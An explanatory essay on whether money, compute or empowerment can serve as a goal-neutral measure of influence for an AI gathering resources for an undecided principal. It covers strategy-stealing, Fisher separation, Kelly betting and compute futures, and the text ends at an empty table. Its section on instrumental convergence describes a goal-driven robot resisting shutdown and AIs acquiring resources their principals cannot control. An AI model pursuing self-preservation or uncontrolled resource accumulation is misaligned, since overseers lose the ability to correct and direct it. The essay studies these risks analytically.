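# Whether a value-neutral measure of resources or influence can be defined

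## Gathering resources for people who have not decided what they want

A value-neutral measure of resources or influence expresses how much someone could achieve from a given position, without favouring any particular goal. Candidates range from sums of money to counts of the outcomes a person can bring about. The subject matters in AI safety because people may ask an AI to gather resources for them before they know what the resources are for. While the AI's principal, the person or group it acts for, is undecided, the AI cannot pursue the principal's goals directly and needs something else to increase.

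A trustee who invests for a small child is also gathering resources for someone who has not decided what they want, and usually chooses money. The trustee can count on shops, courts and schools still being there when the child grows up. An AI that handles a large part of the world's resources can count on less, because its own purchases and building projects affect what will be for sale later. If it accumulates the wrong things, it could rule out futures that the principal would have chosen.

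### The strategy-stealing assumption

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave the problem a widely discussed form. He imagines a world in which unaligned AI, meaning AI that does not try to do what people want, controls 1% of resources and humans control the other 99%. One might hope that at least 99% of the universe's resources would then end up serving things that humans like. The reasoning is that the humans can be treated as 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group gathers influence as effectively as the AI does, the 100 parties are in the same position, so each should expect an equal share and the human groups together should expect 99%.

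The argument comes from Jessica Taylor. *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games* proves a version of it for an idealised contest in which each player picks an action and receives a share of a prize. Shares are never negative and always add up to 1, and if two players exchange actions they also exchange shares. If a coalition contains at least (k − 1)/k of the players, for some whole number k above 1, then given everyone else's strategy it can secure at least (k − 1)/k of the prize in expectation, whatever the unknown facts about the environment turn out to be. To do so, it splits into k − 1 sub-groups, each as large as the opposing side, and each sub-group draws its actions independently from the opposing side's distribution. By symmetry, the opposing side expects no more than any sub-group does, so it expects at most 1/k. Setting k to 100 gives the 99% result. The guarantee rises in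 steps, and a reader of Taylor's post pointed out that in some games a coalition just short of two thirds of the players cannot get more than half.

Taylor saw a major difficulty in copying a rival's plan. The best way to gain resources depends on a coalition's circumstances, so the coalition would have to adapt the plan to its own, and it is not obvious how. The theorem is also removed from the world, because Taylor stipulated that the shares add up to 1 and no player has to say what they are shares of.

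Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption holds that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to shape the long-run future, a human group of similar size has a counterpart that captures about as much flexible influence. (The name comes from game theory, where a player "steals" a strategy by adopting a plan the opponent could have used.) By "flexible" Christiano means that humans can decide later what to do with the influence, which they need to do because they do not yet know what they want in the long run.

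Without flexibility, the 99 groups would gain nothing from copying. If smart AIs inevitably wanted to fill the universe with paperclips, building a very smart AI would be an excellent plan, but only for people who wanted paperclips. By contrast, an aligned AI can copy a plan for making money and send the proceeds to a different bank account. Christiano also describes an intermediate case, a parliament with obscure rules in which some manoeuvres help one set of values and cannot serve another. People there might keep their influence flexible only by keeping the option of setting up a different parliament.

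Christiano finds the assumption plausible because what is achievable in the long run depends largely on facts about distant stars, which nobody can yet change. Human decisions might shift the date of space colonisation by decades, a small change when astronomical events take millions of millennia. Unless they cause extinction, people today therefore affect the long run mainly by changing how much weight different preferences carry, and preferences carry weight when the agents who hold them control resources. This picture treats the long-run future as a division of influence, so the unit in which influence is measured matters all the more.

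Christiano offers the assumption as a default, not an established fact, and lists eleven ways it could fail, starting with AI alignment. Several of these bear on neutrality. In a reply that sorted them, Lukas Finnveden observed that some goals make influence intrinsically easier to gather, because it is easier to build AIs and institutions that pursue easily checked goals and easier for groups to coordinate around simple ones. Wei Dai, also replying, raised the possibility that an unaligned AI gains things useful to itself by using up things humans would have needed. An aligned AI that copied this strategy would do the same damage, and humans would discover it only after working out their goals. Dai set the worry aside for Christiano's proposal, reading it as an interim arrangement that would end before anyone used most of the universe's resources.

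Dai also pressed Christiano on what the aligned AI would do in the interim. Christiano answered that one natural strategy is to "get into a good position to influence the world" and consult the user afterwards. He said that even an AI that understood nothing about the user should do at least as well as one that looks for strategies that are "instrumentally useful for a variety of long-term goals", though Dai doubted that users could tell which resources those strategies ought to secure. Either way, the AI has to recognise a good position before it knows the goal, so it needs some measure of influence, even if only a rough and implicit one.

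### What many goals have in common

It is not obvious that such a measure exists. Suppose one AI pursues paperclips and another pursues a just society. There is no common unit for comparing a billion paperclips with a modest gain in justice, so we cannot clearly say which AI is doing better at its own goal. Christiano met this difficulty in an earlier essay, *Scalable AI control*, which defines the control problem as reducing the extent to which AI systems are better at serving other values than at serving ours. If our values are harder to realise than certain cruder ones, there will be a gap that has nothing to do with the quality of the AI. Christiano concedes that the definition is only really meaningful because many different values share instrumental subgoals, or have extremely similar ones. An evaluator should compare performance on those shared subgoals. Christiano also thinks success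 on them would be valuable in itself, because catastrophes would mostly come from AI systems failing to pursue these subgoals effectively on our behalf.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had earlier described some of the shared subgoals in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk from the year before. A robot whose only goal is to win at chess still has a reason to resist being switched off, since it can't win games while it is off. It also has a reason to acquire space, time, free energy and matter, since more of these helps with almost any goal. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized the idea into a thesis he named instrumental convergence, which states that certain intermediate aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list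 covers self-preservation, keeping one's goals intact, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, judged these arguments compelling but mainly philosophical, and set out to supply formal models.

Bostrom's qualifications to his thesis matter as much as the thesis itself for anyone turning it into a measure. The value of a resource depends on what its owner can make with it, and therefore on the available technology. With mature technology, Bostrom wrote, basic resources "could be processed to serve almost any goal". Stockpiling them may be pointless for an agent that lacks that technology, or one whose rivals have already taken everything within reach. Better technology can also help some people and hurt others. Mechanised looms made textile production more efficient, but the handloom weavers who expected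 to lose their livelihoods may have had good instrumental reasons to oppose them.

Instrumental convergence is therefore only a starting point for defining a neutral measure. It supports the claim that more energy is better than less for most goals, but not for all of them. It does not establish whether a large store of energy is better than a large store of computers, because that depends on the goal.

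### Holding resources and exercising influence

A measure can also go wrong by tracking what an AI holds instead of what its principal can do, since an AI can increase the first while the second falls. In the discussion of his essay, Christiano gave a sample instruction that covers both: make me money, "and then make sure that I remain in control" of the company and its profits. An AI that carried out only the first half might amass a fortune that its principal could never direct, leaving the principal without influence.

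In the same exchange, Dai counted strategic locations, technologies that take a long time to develop, and reputations as resources, alongside physical goods. Most of these are useful to a principal only if the principal can control how they are used. Christiano's list of failures includes two ways to lose that control without losing any property. First, humans may need to stay alive and have time and space to work out what they really want. A rival that cares only about paperclips doesn't have this need and could threaten them with an engineered plague. Second, if an AI defines its goal as whatever one particular person wants, anyone who can manipulate that person can redirect the AI and everything it owns. A measure based only on what the AI owns would not show either loss.

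### Goals, values and bits

Most of the proposed measures use a few ideas from decision theory and information theory. The usual setting is a decision process, in which the world is always in one of a number of states. An agent chooses an available action, which leads to a new state that may depend partly on chance. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) represents a goal by a reward function R, which gives each state a number. If a person wants only to reach a certain mountain hut, R is 1 at the hut and 0 everywhere else.

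Rewards that arrive later usually count for less. A discount rate γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, multiplies each reward once for every step of delay. The optimal value of a state is the most reward, in expectation and discounted over time, that an agent can get from that state under a given reward function:

V(s, R) = the maximum, over all plans, of the expected sum R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

where s₀ is the present state s, and s₁, s₂ and so on are the states that follow. If γ is ½, the person already at the hut can stay there and collect 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which comes to 2. Somebody one step away collects ½ + ¼ + …, or 1, and somebody two steps away gets ½. Turner and colleagues treat optimal value as capturing an agent's ability to achieve the goal that the reward function represents. To describe a position without knowing the goal, one can then look at its optimal values under many reward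 functions at once.

Information theory offers a way to describe a position without any reward function. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

Here p(y) is the probability of each outcome y, and the sum runs over all the outcomes. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, eight equally likely outcomes have 3 bits, and a coin that always lands heads has none. Mutual information is the amount by which knowledge of one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

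I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

The last term is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. Suppose someone sets a light switch to on or off at random. If the lamp always matches the switch, the mutual information between them is 1 bit. If the wire is cut, it is 0 bits, and if the lamp matches the switch nine times in ten, it is about 0.53 bits. This number measures how much control the switch gives over the lamp, and it is the same whether people want light, darkness or do not care.

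The last of these ideas is a warning about any measure at all. A Goodhart effect occurs when a proxy stops tracking what it stood for once someone makes it a target. Let M(x) be the measured score of an option x, F(x) the flexible influence it really gives, and e(x) the error in the measurement:

M(x) = F(x) + e(x)

Suppose a measure of influence correctly scores one option at 10 and scores another at 13 when its real influence is 6. An AI that picks the highest score takes the second option. The more options it searches, the more likely it is to find one whose score is far too high, so a measure that is accurate enough for describing situations can still be a bad goal to give an AI.

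### Four meanings of "value-neutral"

Writers on this subject use "value-neutral", and words close to it, for properties that have little to do with one another.

A goal-free measure is one whose definition mentions no goals, such as energy in joules or the mutual information between a switch and a lamp. In *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) looked for such a measure, starting with the question of whether it is better to own a corkscrew than not. Most people would say yes, even if they had no bottle to open and had not worked through the ways their lives might go. Salge and colleagues suggest that people value being prepared, and they measure preparedness by how much an agent's actions can influence what the agent later perceives.

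Alternatively, a measure can be goal-symmetric, meaning that it takes many possible goals into account and stays the same if their labels are swapped. The average chance of success over a list of goals is one such measure, but it still depends on how the list is written. Suppose the list has two entries, protecting forests and building cities. If someone splits the second into "building cities in the north" and "building cities in the south", city-building gets two thirds of the weight in the average instead of half, although nobody's wishes have changed.

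Dominance compares situations without adding up their value across goals. One situation dominates another if it is at least as good for every possible goal and better for some. A principal who later settles on any of those goals will have no reason to regret choosing the dominating situation. But many pairs of situations cannot be ranked this way, because each is better than the other for some goal.

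The equal-benefit test applies to actions and algorithms more than to situations. An evaluator works out, for each goal in a set, how much better the goal fares after the action than it would have fared if the AI had done nothing, and checks that the gains are about the same size. In the notation above, the gain for a goal R is

gain(R) = V(s after acting, R) − V(s after doing nothing, R)

and the action passes if this number varies little from one goal to another. The test needs a common scale. Doubling every number in a reward function leaves the goal itself unchanged and yet doubles the gain, so the evaluator has to fix the units of each goal before making any comparison.

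A measure or an action can be neutral in one of these ways and partial in another. Tonnes of iron are a goal-free measure, but an extra tonne helps a bridge-builder far more than a monk who wants silence, so giving a tonne fails the equal-benefit test. An average over goals is goal-symmetric, but it can rise when an action helps one goal greatly and harms all the others slightly. An action that sets every goal back by ten percentage points treats them all equally, but doing nothing dominates it. An action that helps one goal and leaves the rest unchanged produces a dominating situation but fails the equal-benefit test. Calling a measure neutral without naming the sense therefore leaves out most of what a principal would want to know about it.

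### The three-holdings example

An invented case illustrates the differences. An AI must acquire one of three holdings, A, B or C, for an undecided principal. After the AI chooses, the principal adopts one of four goals and uses the holding to pursue it.

With A, the principal has a 50% chance of achieving whichever goal they pursue, and every failure leads to the same "nothing" outcome. With B, the principal can achieve goal 1 or goal 2 with certainty, but can never achieve goal 3 or goal 4. With C, the principal can produce any one of 16 distinguishable outcomes, none of which serves any of the four goals. If the AI does nothing, the principal has a 40% chance at each goal.

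| What the AI does | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Goal 3 | Goal 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquires A | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Acquires B | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Acquires C | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Does nothing | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The figures are the principal's chances of success, not the AI's, so they describe influence that the principal can exercise. They are also optimal values, because if each goal is worth 1 when the principal attains it, however long it takes, and 0 otherwise, the highest expected value the principal can get from a holding is the probability of success.

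Holding A is better than doing nothing for all four goals, by 50% to 40%, and better than holding C for all four, by 50% to 0%. A therefore dominates both, and an AI that knows the principal will adopt one of these goals can rule out doing nothing and holding C without guessing which goal it will be. But if the principal might instead want one of the 16 patterns for its own sake, C would be the best holding for that goal and A would no longer dominate it.

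Dominance does not rank A against B. A principal who adopts goal 1 or goal 2 does better with B, by 100% to 50%, and a principal who adopts goal 3 or goal 4 does better with A, by 50% to 0%. For the same reason, dominance does not rank B against doing nothing. To choose between A and B, the AI would need either a guess about which goals the principal is likely to adopt or a rule for weighing a gain on two goals against a loss on the other two.

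## Money and computing power as the measure

The managers of a large company have a problem much like that of an AI with an undecided principal. They work for thousands of shareholders who want different things, and they don't know what most shareholders will do with the proceeds. Finance courses still teach managers to maximize a single number, the company's market value. A theorem justifies this goal, and it is the best argument for using money as a neutral measure of resources.

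### Fisher's separation theorem

In *The Theory of Interest* (1930), the economist Irving Fisher imagined a landowner who could use a plot for farming, forestry or mining. Farming brings in $450 a year for ever. Forestry brings in nothing for two years, $300 in the third year, $400 in the fourth, and $500 a year for ever after that. Mining brings in $2,000 in the first year and $200 less each year after that, until the mine runs out after ten years.

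Fisher compares the three uses by present value, the sum someone would have to lend today at the market interest rate to receive the same payments. At 5%, mining is worth $9,110, farming $9,000 and forestry $8,820. So even a landowner who wants a steady income should mine the land. In the first year, the landowner lends out $1,544.50 of the $2,000 the mine yields and lives on the remaining $455.50. In the ninth year the mine yields only $400, and repayments from earlier loans make up the rest. By the time the mine is empty, the loans have grown into a fund that pays $455.50 a year for ever, $5.50 more than farming. A landowner who prefers to wait and have more later can copy the forestry pattern by mining and lending, and ends up with $516 a year instead of $500.

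The landowner's first decision, to mine, did not depend on taste, because mining has the highest present value for everybody. Taste affected only the second decision, how much to lend and when. Economists call this result the Fisher separation theorem, and *On the Theory of Optimal Investment Decision* (Hirshleifer, 1958) carried it into the modern theory of investment.

The general argument is short. Suppose that somebody sells every good, at prices that do not change when one person buys or sells. A holder with wealth W can then afford any bundle of goods that satisfies

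p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … ≤ W

where x₁ is the amount of the first good, p₁ is its price, and so on. Anyone with 110 can afford every bundle that someone with 100 can afford, and some others besides. Whatever the goal, the best bundle in the larger collection is at least as good as the best in the smaller one. More wealth therefore dominates less wealth. Under these conditions dominance leaves no pair of holdings unranked, because of any two sums of money one is larger or they are equal.

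Lee and Senchack (1980), in *On the Social Optimality of the Value Maximization Criterion*, state the main condition, which is that the firm's activities must not affect the prices of the things its shareholders consume. If that holds, maximizing shareholders' wealth gives each of them the most of whatever they want, and nobody has to combine their preferences into one. That was a large part of the separation theorem's appeal. According to Friesen (2026), in *The History of Shareholder-Centered Models in Finance*, economists had adopted Max Weber's ideal of a value-free social science, and Kenneth Arrow had shown in 1951 that there is in general no ideal way to weigh several people's interests against one another. Eugene Fama and Merton Miller conceded in 1972 that this difficulty also applied to a company's shareholders, and used the separation theorem to avoid it. An AI can use the same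 solution by treating each person its principal might become as a shareholder.

In the three-holdings example, suppose A sells for 5, B for 7 and C for 2, and the 40% chance that comes with doing nothing sells for 4. A sure claim on goal 1 or goal 2 costs 7, on goal 3 costs 6, and on goal 4 costs 10. The market also sells partial chances in proportion, so a 50% chance at goal 3 costs 3. Once the principal has adopted a goal, they may sell the holding and buy the best chance at it they can afford.

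| Holding | Market value | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Goal 3 | Goal 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 7 | 100% | 100% | 100%, with 1 left over | 70% |
| A | 5 | 71% | 71% | 83% | 50% |
| Nothing acquired | 4 | 57% | 57% | 67% | 40% |
| C | 2 | 29% | 29% | 33% | 20% |

A principal who ends up wanting goal 3 should hold B, even though B can never achieve goal 3 by itself. They can sell B for 7, buy the claim for 6 and have 1 left over. With trade, B dominates A, and an AI that compared prices would have found this without knowing that the goals existed.

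B's value to a principal depends on what sellers offer. If nobody sells goal 3, or any chance at it, a principal who wants it gets nothing from B but would have had a 50% chance with A.

### Missing markets and large holders

Complete markets require that people can trade, today, claims on every good at every date and in every circumstance, such as a house in a particular town in 2060 if the coast has flooded. Grossman and Hart (1979), in *A Theory of Competitive Equilibrium in Stock Market Economies*, pointed out that when some of these markets are missing, a firm's profits at different times and in different circumstances do not add up to a single index, so "maximize profit" is no longer a definite aim. Suppose one project pays 100 in a drought and another pays 100 in a flood. If people can trade drought and flood insurance, the insurance prices show which project is worth more. If they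 can't, a farmer on dry land will prefer the first project, someone with a riverside house will prefer the second, and neither can trade one payoff for the other. Grossman and Hart proposed that firms maximize a weighted sum of their shareholders' own valuations, which brings back the tastes that the theorem had allowed managers to ignore.

Later results are more favorable to money as a measure. Hart (1979), in *On Shareholder Unanimity in Large Stock Market Economies*, argues that if every firm is negligible relative to the whole economy, shareholders will still want it to maximize the market value of its shares, even when some markets are missing, although they may disagree about how to do it. Sabarwal (2007), in *Value Maximization as an Ex-Post Consistent Firm Objective When Markets are Incomplete*, argues that rules for maximizing value can fit shareholders' preferences after the fact.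 So for an AI that manages a modest fortune in a large economy, missing markets may be a smaller problem for money as a measure than the formal definition suggests.

Hart's result does not apply to an AI that manages a large part of the world's wealth, because such an AI is large enough to move prices. Its purchases push prices up and its sales push them down, so the market value of its holdings overstates what they would fetch. *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (Hart and Zingales, 2017) gives the example of a General Motors shareholder who also buys cars and may prefer low car prices to high profits. Similarly, an AI could make its principal richer on paper by cornering the supply of something the principal will later need to buy.

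Fisher wrote that society as a whole cannot reshape its income by borrowing and lending, because "there is no one outside to trade with". This limit matters for the strategy-stealing argument. One human group can clear a forest, bank the money and buy a different forest later. If all 99 groups do this, each is richer, but none can buy a forest later because nobody has one to sell.

### Goods that are not for sale

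In 1970 Milton Friedman argued that companies should make money and leave good works to their owners, who can spend the profits on them. Hart and Zingales agree in the case of charity, since a shareholder can give away a dollar as effectively as a company can. They disagree when the profit and the harm come from the same act and the owners can't undo the harm cheaply. For example, if a retailer sells the high-capacity magazines used in mass shootings, stopping the sales may do more than passing the profits to shareholders who then donate to gun-control campaigns. They also doubt that there is always a project that reverses drilling for oil.

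Their model makes the boundary exact. A company can act cleanly and earn a profit of π_clean, or act dirtily, earn π_dirty and do damage worth d to other people. A shareholder puts a weight λ, between 0 and 1, on doing what is best for society as a whole. For each share of the company they own, they value the dirty action at π_dirty − λd and the clean one at π_clean, so they vote for the clean action when

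λ > (π_dirty − π_clean) / d

If the dirty action earns 100, the clean one earns 90, and the damage is 30, everyone with a λ above one third votes for the clean action. If the damage is only 10, voting for the clean action requires a λ above 1, so nobody does. The second case is like charity, because clean conduct costs the company exactly as much as the damage it prevents, and a shareholder who cares can put the extra 10 towards repairs instead.

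An undecided principal doesn't know their own λ, or which harms they will mind. An AI that picks the dirty action on their behalf is betting either that they will not mind or that money will repair the damage. Some damage, such as the loss of a species or a language, cannot be repaired. Hart and Zingales would have shareholders vote on company policy, and they observe in *The New Corporate Governance* that shareholders already press companies on environmental and social issues, sometimes at the cost of market value. A principal without settled goals cannot vote on everything, but they may still be able to tell the AI that certain ways of making money are off limits.

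Some things lose their point when somebody buys them. Friesen's main example is work that gives a person a sense of purpose and a place among colleagues. Fisher left such satisfactions out of his theory because nobody can measure them directly, and used what people pay as a substitute. That was reasonable for a theory of interest rates, but it means that the market value of a holding was never meant as a guide for a principal who will care mostly about friendship, craft or belonging.

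### Whose wants set the prices

Prices depend on both how strongly people want things and how much money they have. In the example above, B may sell for 7 because rich people want goals 1 and 2. If the money belonged to people who wanted goal 3, B would be cheaper and the claim on goal 3 would be more expensive, even though the holdings and the four goals stayed the same.

While the theorem's conditions hold, this does not affect which holding is best, because the principal can sell B to whoever values it, but it does affect how far the proceeds go. A principal with cheap, unusual tastes can do a great deal, while one who wants what the rich want will have to outbid them. Prices also guide production. If an AI spends decades maximizing market value, it will build what people with money want during those decades, and may leave the principal to find later that nobody has developed what the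 principal needs.

The interest rate is a price too, and small changes in it can reverse a ranking. At 3% instead of 5%, forestry on Fisher's plot is worth about $15,440, farming $15,000 and mining $9,800, the opposite of the order at 5%. The landowner's tastes have not changed, but other people in the market have become more willing to wait for their money. Fisher warned that for someone who cannot borrow and lend freely and without risk, the use with the highest present value may not be the best one. An AI that invests for a principal who will decide in fifty years needs fifty-year loans, which few people offer.

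Christiano's proposal uses a different source of valuations. In discussing the strategy-stealing assumption, Christiano describes the AI that people would actually deploy as a copy of a still smarter AI, whose valuations of resources reflect everything unaligned AIs know about which resources will help, even if the user cannot tell which ones those are. Such valuations could correct for a market that misprices something important, but they still depend on some set of purposes, which Christiano does not specify.

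### Choosing the basket

Even with working markets, money is a poor unit over long periods because its buying power changes. Statisticians correct for this by pricing a fixed basket of goods at two dates. Suppose an AI manages 1,000 for its principal when a house and a computer each cost 100. Years later it has 1,500, a house costs 200 and a computer costs 50. The principal's wealth has fallen from 10 houses to 7.5, but risen from 10 computers to 30. In baskets of one house and one computer, it has risen from 5 to 6. So the AI has lost a quarter of its principal's real wealth, tripled it or raised it by a fifth, depending on which goods are in the basket.

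Economists call this the index-number problem. A basket gives each want a weight, so whoever chooses the basket chooses whose wants count. Most official price indices weight goods by total household spending, so households that spend more have more influence. An undecided principal may be nothing like the average spender, and the goods they will want may not exist yet. A similar problem arises in research on firms. Ventura (2004), in *Investment Decisions and Normalization with Incomplete Markets*, shows that when markets are incomplete, the rules for combining shareholders' valuations proposed by Grossman and Hart and by Jacques Drèze can select different investments depending on which good is the unit of account.

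John Rawls's primary goods, which a person is supposed to want whatever else they want, are also a kind of basket, chosen by a philosopher. An AI could avoid choosing a basket by holding assets in the same proportions as the whole market, but those proportions depend on prices, which depend on what people with money want.

### How much to risk

An AI that tries to make money, as AI agents do in some recent experiments, also has to choose what exactly to maximize, because investments have uncertain results. The usual candidates are expected wealth, the expected logarithm of wealth, and the chance of reaching some target.

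The logarithm comes from John Kelly, an engineer at Bell Labs, who proposed in 1956 that a gambler should maximize the long-run growth rate of their money. Take a bet at even odds that wins with probability p. A gambler who stakes a fraction f of their wealth each time has an expected log growth per bet of

p log(1 + f) + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

This is largest when f = 2p − 1. If the bet wins 60% of the time, the gambler should stake 20%.

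Suppose an AI starts with 100 and can make this 60% bet twice. The table compares Kelly's rule with two other plans. Under the last plan, the AI stakes 25, stops if it wins, and otherwise stakes 50 of the remaining 75.

| Plan | Possible results | Expected wealth | Geometric mean | Chance of at least 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stake everything twice | 400 (36%), 0 (64%) | 144 | 0 | 36% |
| Stake 20% twice (Kelly) | 144 (36%), 96 (48%), 64 (16%) | 108 | 104 | 36% |
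| Stake 25, then 50 if the first bet loses | 125 (84%), 25 (16%) | 109 | 97 | 84% |

The geometric mean is highest exactly when the expected logarithm is. Each plan is the best possible by one standard and worse by the others. Somebody who needs 125 for an operation should choose the last plan. A donor should stake everything if they care only about expected vaccinations, each extra unit of money buys one more, and there are always more people to vaccinate. Kelly's plan suits a person who values each doubling of wealth equally. An AI with an undecided principal does not know which of these people it works for, and more data about the bets would not help it find out.

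Supporters of Kelly's rule answer that luck evens out over enough bets. Over a long series, the Kelly gambler almost certainly ends up ahead of anyone who stakes a different fixed fraction, so it might seem that an AI investing over a very long period can ignore tastes for risk. The economist Paul Samuelson rejected this conclusion. His 1979 note *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (Samuelson, 2011) grants that the Kelly gambler will "with odds that go to one" beat someone who bets to suit their own taste for risk. This does not weaken his objection, because coming out ahead more often is not the same as getting more of what one wants.

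The 60% bet shows why. Suppose a cautious person values a final wealth of W at −1/W, so that losses hurt them far more than gains help. Their best stake is about 10% of their wealth, however many bets they make. After 1,000 bets, a Kelly gambler has more money than they do about 94% of the time. The cautious person is still right to stake 10%, because the Kelly gambler does worse in the other cases, which matter most to this person. The donor who adopts Kelly's rule makes the opposite mistake and stakes too little. Staking everything leads to ruin almost every time, but it raises expected wealth by 20% per bet, compared with 4% under Kelly's rule, because of the tiny chance of an enormous fortune.

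Samuelson's earlier article *Risk and Uncertainty* makes a related point about a colleague who refused a single favourable bet that might lose $100 but would take a hundred such bets. Losing all hundred, and so $10,000, is extremely unlikely, but repeating the bet adds risks together instead of removing them. Anyone who would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth they might reach should refuse the last of the hundred, and therefore the one before it, and so on back to the first.

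Many investors who accept Samuelson's point still use Kelly's rule, but stake only a fraction of what it recommends. That is sensible for a person who knows roughly how cautious they are, but an undecided principal would have to guess the fraction too.

### Computing power

Given these difficulties, one might look for a resource more basic than money, and for an AI the obvious candidate is computing power. Money helps an AI only if someone will sell it something, whereas more chips let it run more copies of itself, think longer about each problem and train better successors. A count of operations also does not depend on anyone's goals, and inflation does not affect it. The Full FX's *CME to Launch Compute Futures* quotes Pete Keavey of the exchange operator CME Group, who calls compute "the currency of the AI age" and likens it to oil in the twentieth century. Keavey had a product to sell,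 but his description is a fair summary of the idea's appeal.

For an undecided principal, though, compute has the disadvantage that it can't be stored, unlike money and oil. Yang Chen (2026) notes in *CME将于10月5日推出GPU算力期货*, a Chinese news report, that the value of an hour of chip time disappears if the chip stands idle. An AI can own chips for later, but they age. If the price of a given amount of computing halves every three years, a chip bought today will earn a quarter of its original rent after six years, assuming it still works. The money spent on the chip would have grown by about a third if lent at 5% instead. An AI that gathers compute for someone who will decide in twenty years therefore has to keep converting it into something that lasts, such as money, inventions or newer chips, and each conversion favours some uses over others.

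Chips are also useless without electricity. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, draws up to 700 watts, so a month of continuous use at that power takes about 500 kilowatt-hours before any cooling. Replacements come from a handful of manufacturers, and governments can stop the supply. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider applications to export Nvidia's H200 to China case by case instead of presuming refusal, but it kept the presumption for stronger chips such as the B200. A principal in Beijing and a principal in Texas with equal budgets for chips therefore do not have equal access to computing power, and a new rule could change either one's access.

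Computing power also has no agreed unit. An hour on a B200 does more than an hour on an H100, but how much more depends on the task, since some tasks need raw speed and others need memory or fast connections between chips. Adding up a mixed stock of chips therefore raises the index-number problem again. Yang reports that rental prices also vary widely by provider and contract length. However, the data company Silicon Data publishes daily rental price benchmarks for the H100, the B200 and two other chips, and Wong and Graham (2026), in *The GPU compute index race begins*, describe how major exchanges have teamed up with competing benchmark providers.

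Futures, contracts that fix a price today for a later date, have developed more slowly. In August 2026 CME Group (2026) announced futures on Silicon Data's H100 and B200 indices for 5 October, subject to regulatory review. Campbell then reported in *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the American regulator, would not approve them in time. CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, complained that the review was long even though the prediction market Kalshi already offered a similar product, according to Bautzer (2026) in *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*. In late October Duffy still hoped for approval "sooner rather than later", Basar (2026) reported in *CME on Track for Record Year*. By then the regulator had received more than 100 responses to a request for comment, and exchanges were still preparing their launches,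 according to Srinivasan (2026) in *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*.

Even with approval, these contracts would do little for an undecided principal. According to CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy*, each covers 730 chip-hours, about a month's use of one chip, with dates up to 36 months ahead, and pays out in cash. If rents rose, a holder would receive cash but no chips, which would help little if a government ban or a power shortage had caused the rise. The theory behind the prices is also weaker than for most commodities. If gold for delivery next year costs too much, a trader can buy gold now, store it and deliver it later, which ties the future price to the present one. Nobody can store chip time, so a futures price for compute lacks this tie and is closer to a forecast.

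Compute is very useful to a principal who wants to prove theorems, design medicines, write software or run many digital minds, or whose goal depends on outthinking a rival. It is much less useful to one who wants to keep a valley unspoiled, needs the trust of neighbours or wants to be left alone. Such a principal can rent out the chips, but then the benefit comes from the rent, and the conditions for money apply again. In the three-holdings example, if C were a data centre and A and B contained no chips, an AI that maximized compute would choose C, even though C is useless for all four goals unless somebody wants to buy it.

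## Empowerment: counting the outcomes an agent can bring about

*Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control* (2005), by the computer scientists Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv, compares money with two other things that let whoever has them do more. A bacterium that feeds on sugar lives longer where sugar is plentiful, so it can reach more places, and a chimpanzee of high rank has a wider choice of mates. Sugar, rank and money have no common unit, but each gives whoever has it more control over what happens next. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed measuring that control directly and called the measure empowerment.

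Computing an agent's empowerment requires knowing which actions it can take and what it would observe after each, but not what it wants. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv summarize the idea as "everything else being equal, keep your options open." They were mainly interested in animals, which often can't learn from a mistake because it kills them. An inborn preference for situations with more control would steer an animal away from danger in advance. An AI whose principal hasn't decided what they want also has to judge situations in advance.

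### The definition

Suppose an agent fixes a sequence of n actions in advance, carries it out, and then looks at the result. Its n-step empowerment is

E = the maximum, over all p(a), of I(A; S)

where A is the sequence of actions, p(a) is the probability of choosing each sequence, S is what the agent observes after the last action, and I is mutual information. Communication engineers call this maximum the capacity of a channel. An engineer asks how much a receiver can learn about a message from a noisy signal. Here the agent's choice of actions takes the place of the message, and the agent's own later observation takes the place of the signal.

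The definition takes a maximum because empowerment measures what an agent could do, regardless of its habits. For example, if someone never turns their lamp off, the mutual information between the switch and the lamp is 0 bits, because neither ever changes. But they could turn it off, and choosing on or off with equal probability maximizes the mutual information, giving 1 bit.

In a world without chance, the formula reduces to counting. Each sequence of actions then has exactly one result, so nothing about S remains uncertain once A is known, and the mutual information equals the entropy of S. Entropy is highest when all the results are equally likely, so

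E = log₂(number of distinguishable results the agent can reach)

A person who can reach any of eight rooms has 3 bits of empowerment, even if hundreds of different routes lead to each room.

When results depend partly on chance, computers usually find the maximum with the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto published separately in 1972. It starts by giving every sequence the same probability. For each sequence it then calculates how far the likely results differ from the results of choosing at random:

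d(a) = Σ p(s | a) log₂ [p(s | a) / p(s)]

The algorithm multiplies each sequence's probability by 2 to the power d(a), rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, and repeats. Sequences with distinctive results gain probability, and those whose results overlap with many others lose it. The average of d(a) approaches the empowerment.

In the three-holdings example, A lets the principal aim at any of four goals, so the principal's empowerment would be 2 bits if every attempt succeeded. But half of the attempts end in the same outcome, "nothing", which carries no information about the intended goal, so the empowerment is only 1 bit.

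| What the AI does | What the principal can bring about | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
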